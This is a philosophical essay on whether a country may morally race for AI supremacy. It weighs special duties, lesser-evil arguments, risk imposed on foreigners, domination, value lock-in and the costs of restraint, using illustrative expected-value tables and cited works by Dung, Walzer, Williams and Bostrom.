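Most people who recommend a race appeal to the national interest. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that the national interest is not enough for a moral case. On a cosmopolitan view, which counts everyone equally wherever they live, a country's victory must make the whole world much better, not just the winner.

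### Three justifications

| Justification | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A special duty to one's own citizens | Supremacy would make them safer than any agreement on offer, and they would share in what it brought |
| Defending free societies against lasting tyranny | A rival would otherwise win and rule other peoples, nobody could later overthrow it, and the democracy would itself stay free |
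| The lesser evil | Someone will win whatever happens, the rival would be worse, and racing does more to improve the odds than to add danger |

Almost everyone accepts some version of the special duty. Parents may feed their own children before other people's, and governments may spend taxes on their own hospitals. The political philosopher Robert Goodin explains this as a division of labour. Everyone's interests matter equally, but states protect them better if each looks after its own people. On that account, the duty does not permit a state to endanger people whom other states are supposed to protect. People who think national ties matter in themselves usually still hold that a state may help its own citizens first but may not harm foreigners to do so.

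Defending free societies is a better argument for supremacy, because self-defence can justify some harm to others. Rendall and colleagues oppose an AI race but call Leopold Aschenbrenner's fear of enduring totalitarian rule reasonable. A tyranny with supremacy in AI would not need soldiers who might refuse orders, and it might have no foreign enemies left to defeat it.

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that repression at home does not make a country a threat to others. It argues that the relevant test is aggression, and that the United States has been much more aggressive than China this century. The distinction between repression and aggression is fair for ordinary states but weaker for a supreme one, because a government that could rule everyone might treat everyone as it treats its own dissidents. By the same reasoning, America's treatment of weaker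 countries matters too, but neither country's record shows what it would do if nobody could resist.

The political theorist Michael Walzer's idea of a "supreme emergency" suggests how urgent a threat must be to justify a bid for supremacy in AI. Walzer thought the British bombing of German cities might have been justified while Britain stood alone against Hitler, but not after the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war. In his view, a government may break a rule as basic as the one against bombing civilians only when a terrible defeat is close. China is months behind in AI and shows little public sign of racing to superintelligence, so the threat does not yet look close enough.

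According to the lesser-evil argument, supremacy is bad but a rival's would be worse. Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and work faster. Williams didn't think it was obvious that George should accept, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. But many readers think he should take the job, and a government with millions of people to protect has less right than George to put its own moral integrity first.

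### Risking other people's lives

If an American project had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll would be 410 million, given a world population of about 8.2 billion. Americans are about 4 percent of humanity, so some 393 million of those expected deaths would be among people who cannot vote in American elections.

Drivers endanger pedestrians every day without asking them, and nobody could live normally if everyone at risk had a veto. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson therefore proposes a weaker test than consent, under which exposing people to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving roughly meets this test, since pedestrians also need ambulances and deliveries. A race for national supremacy in AI does badly on it, because foreigners would bear most of the risk without controlling it, and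 their countries would be weaker if the race were won.

Some foreigners might accept the risk anyway. A Taiwanese voter might prefer a 5 percent chance of death to rule by Beijing. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the same preference, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that such thinking could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. A person may reasonably make that choice for themselves, but a government would be making it for everyone, including Brazilians and Indonesians who may fear death much more than Chinese power.

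The 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues quote, makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for ending a ban but does not specify which public has to agree. An American majority would be better than no vote, but it would not represent the 96 percent of the world's people who live outside the United States.

### Power that others cannot contest

The republican theory of freedom, named after the Roman republic, explains why it may not be enough for a supreme country to use its power kindly. A common liberal view holds that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, but republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit think people must also be free from domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) defines domination as a stronger party's ability to interfere in a weaker party's life at its own discretion and without accountability. The slave of a kind master is still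 unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time and the slave has to keep him happy.

If the United States became supreme in AI, it might cure diseases in Kenya and never threaten anyone. Kenyans would still live well only because Americans allowed it, and Kenya's government would think carefully before offending Washington.

A treaty that let other countries appeal against American decisions would help only if they could enforce the result. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) similarly argues that a formal right to override a superintelligence would be worth little if people could not use it in practice. Legislators can control an independent central bank because they can change its mandate, and occasionally do. Even in a country that no other country could resist, citizens might be no better off than foreigners if they depended on a superintelligence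 they could not overrule.

Defenders of supremacy can reply that dictators already dominate billions of people, and that a supreme democracy could free them. *The Domination of States* counters that dominating any state, even an unrepresentative one, also means dominating its people, because they lose the basic power to shape their own political order. The democracy would still have power over them after it removed the dictator.

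The republican idea seems too strong as an objection to every foreign intervention, since the Allies occupied Japan from 1945 to 1952 and left it a democracy. It is more convincing against lasting supremacy, because the dominant country's power never ends. But it gives less guidance if some country is bound to dominate the rest and the only choice is which one.

### Fixing one society's values

Value lock-in happens when one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. A government that achieved AI supremacy might cause it by training its AI systems to enforce the values of its time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use William MacAskill's word "mistopia" for a world that avoids the other AI disasters but remains permanently worse than it could have been.

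If the United States had fixed its values in 1800, it would have kept slavery. Switzerland would have gone on denying women the vote in national elections if it had fixed its values in 1970. Many people in both countries were confident that they were right. It would be surprising if the present generation were the first to have made no serious moral mistakes.

One way to handle moral uncertainty is to imagine a "moral parliament", in which each ethical theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. No delegate could be sure of winning every vote, so most would want to be able to reopen decisions, and would have good reason to oppose giving one country's values permanent control.

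Some entrenchment is good, such as constitutional bans on slavery. But people can amend a constitution, and they can learn from countries that do things differently. A supreme state that wanted to preserve this learning would have to leave other countries strong enough to disagree with it, which means giving up some of its supremacy. Fear of a rival's lock-in is a reason to stop the rival from becoming supreme, but it is a reason to seek supremacy only if nothing else would stop the rival.

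### Two buttons

Suppose that only the American president has a button that would give the United States lasting supremacy, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone instead. Pressing it makes sense only if success would improve the world at least a nineteenth as much as extinction would harm it. This is very hard to believe for someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent, but easier for someone who expects lasting tyranny if nobody presses the button.

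If Xi Jinping had the only button and sincerely believed that Chinese supremacy would be good for the world, most Americans would say he must not press it. They might think a democracy would rule better, and they may well be right, but that affects only the value of success and does not lower the 5 percent or give an Indian farmer a say. Anyone who objects that Xi has no right to gamble with other people's lives has to say the same about the president.

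The choice is harder when both leaders have buttons and the first press disables the other button. The president might then press only to stop Xi. Suppose American supremacy would leave the world no better or worse than it is today. The last column of the table shows how bad Chinese supremacy would have to be, as a share of how bad extinction is, to justify pressing.

| Chance that Xi presses if the president does not | Extinction risk added by pressing | Chance of Chinese supremacy prevented | How bad it must be |
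|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 points | 19% | 21% |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 47.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.5 points | 85.5% | 0.6% |

The lesser-evil argument is therefore strong if the rival is almost certain to press and much weaker if it probably won't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether extinction is much worse than a rival's supremacy. They also take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, a case they think is unrealistic because a country that races makes its rival more likely to race.

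In one of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff tables, whether a country should race depends on how its choice affects its rival's. If the rival holds back, the country gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never the worse choice if the rival's decision is already fixed. But if racing made the rival certain to race, holding back would be better as long as the rival then had more than a one in three chance of holding back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

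"Someone else will do it" is a poor excuse for a government whose own pursuit of AI supremacy brings its competitor into the race. The excuse is reasonable for George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example who is offered a job in weapons research, because his replacement is ready to start whatever he does. A government that did not start the race still has to try seriously to stop it before using the excuse, for example by offering a limit that both sides could check.

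### The same questions for restraint

Restraint would leave people under tyranny, and a treaty might help their rulers by treating them as partners. Failing to rescue someone is usually less wrong than endangering them, but it still matters, especially if rescue would be easy. Here it would be hard, because a democracy would first have to win a dangerous race and then use its power inside a nuclear-armed country.

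An enforced halt would also involve domination. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a small country could do little about a rule that Washington and Beijing had agreed on. Two rivals with vetoes would at least check each other, a constraint that a single supreme state would not face. Giving other countries votes and adding an independent court would reduce the problem further, though it would slow decisions.

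People would also die if cures were delayed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, that risk would have to be below 33 percent.

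The 97 percent figure is not a sensible guide to policy. It assumes that 1,400 years of life are exactly 35 times as valuable as 40, although Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. It also leaves out future generations. In his more complicated models, which allow for safety research, the best delay is usually between zero and several years. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not endorse this focus on existing people all things considered, but that it might deserve a voice in a moral parliament.

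Delaying advanced AI would harm some people more than others. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. A dying patient in Dhaka would have no more say in an American-Chinese halt than in an American-Chinese race. But people in similar positions can disagree. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. He calls the case for acceleration that he finds in recent papers by Bostrom and Amodei "abhorrent".

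Bostrom argues for building superintelligence, not for letting one country control it. He assumes that the cures reach everyone, which a joint project could arrange at least as well as a supreme state. In many of his models, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the system to study. A country in a close race would risk falling behind if it paused, unless its rival agreed to wait as well.
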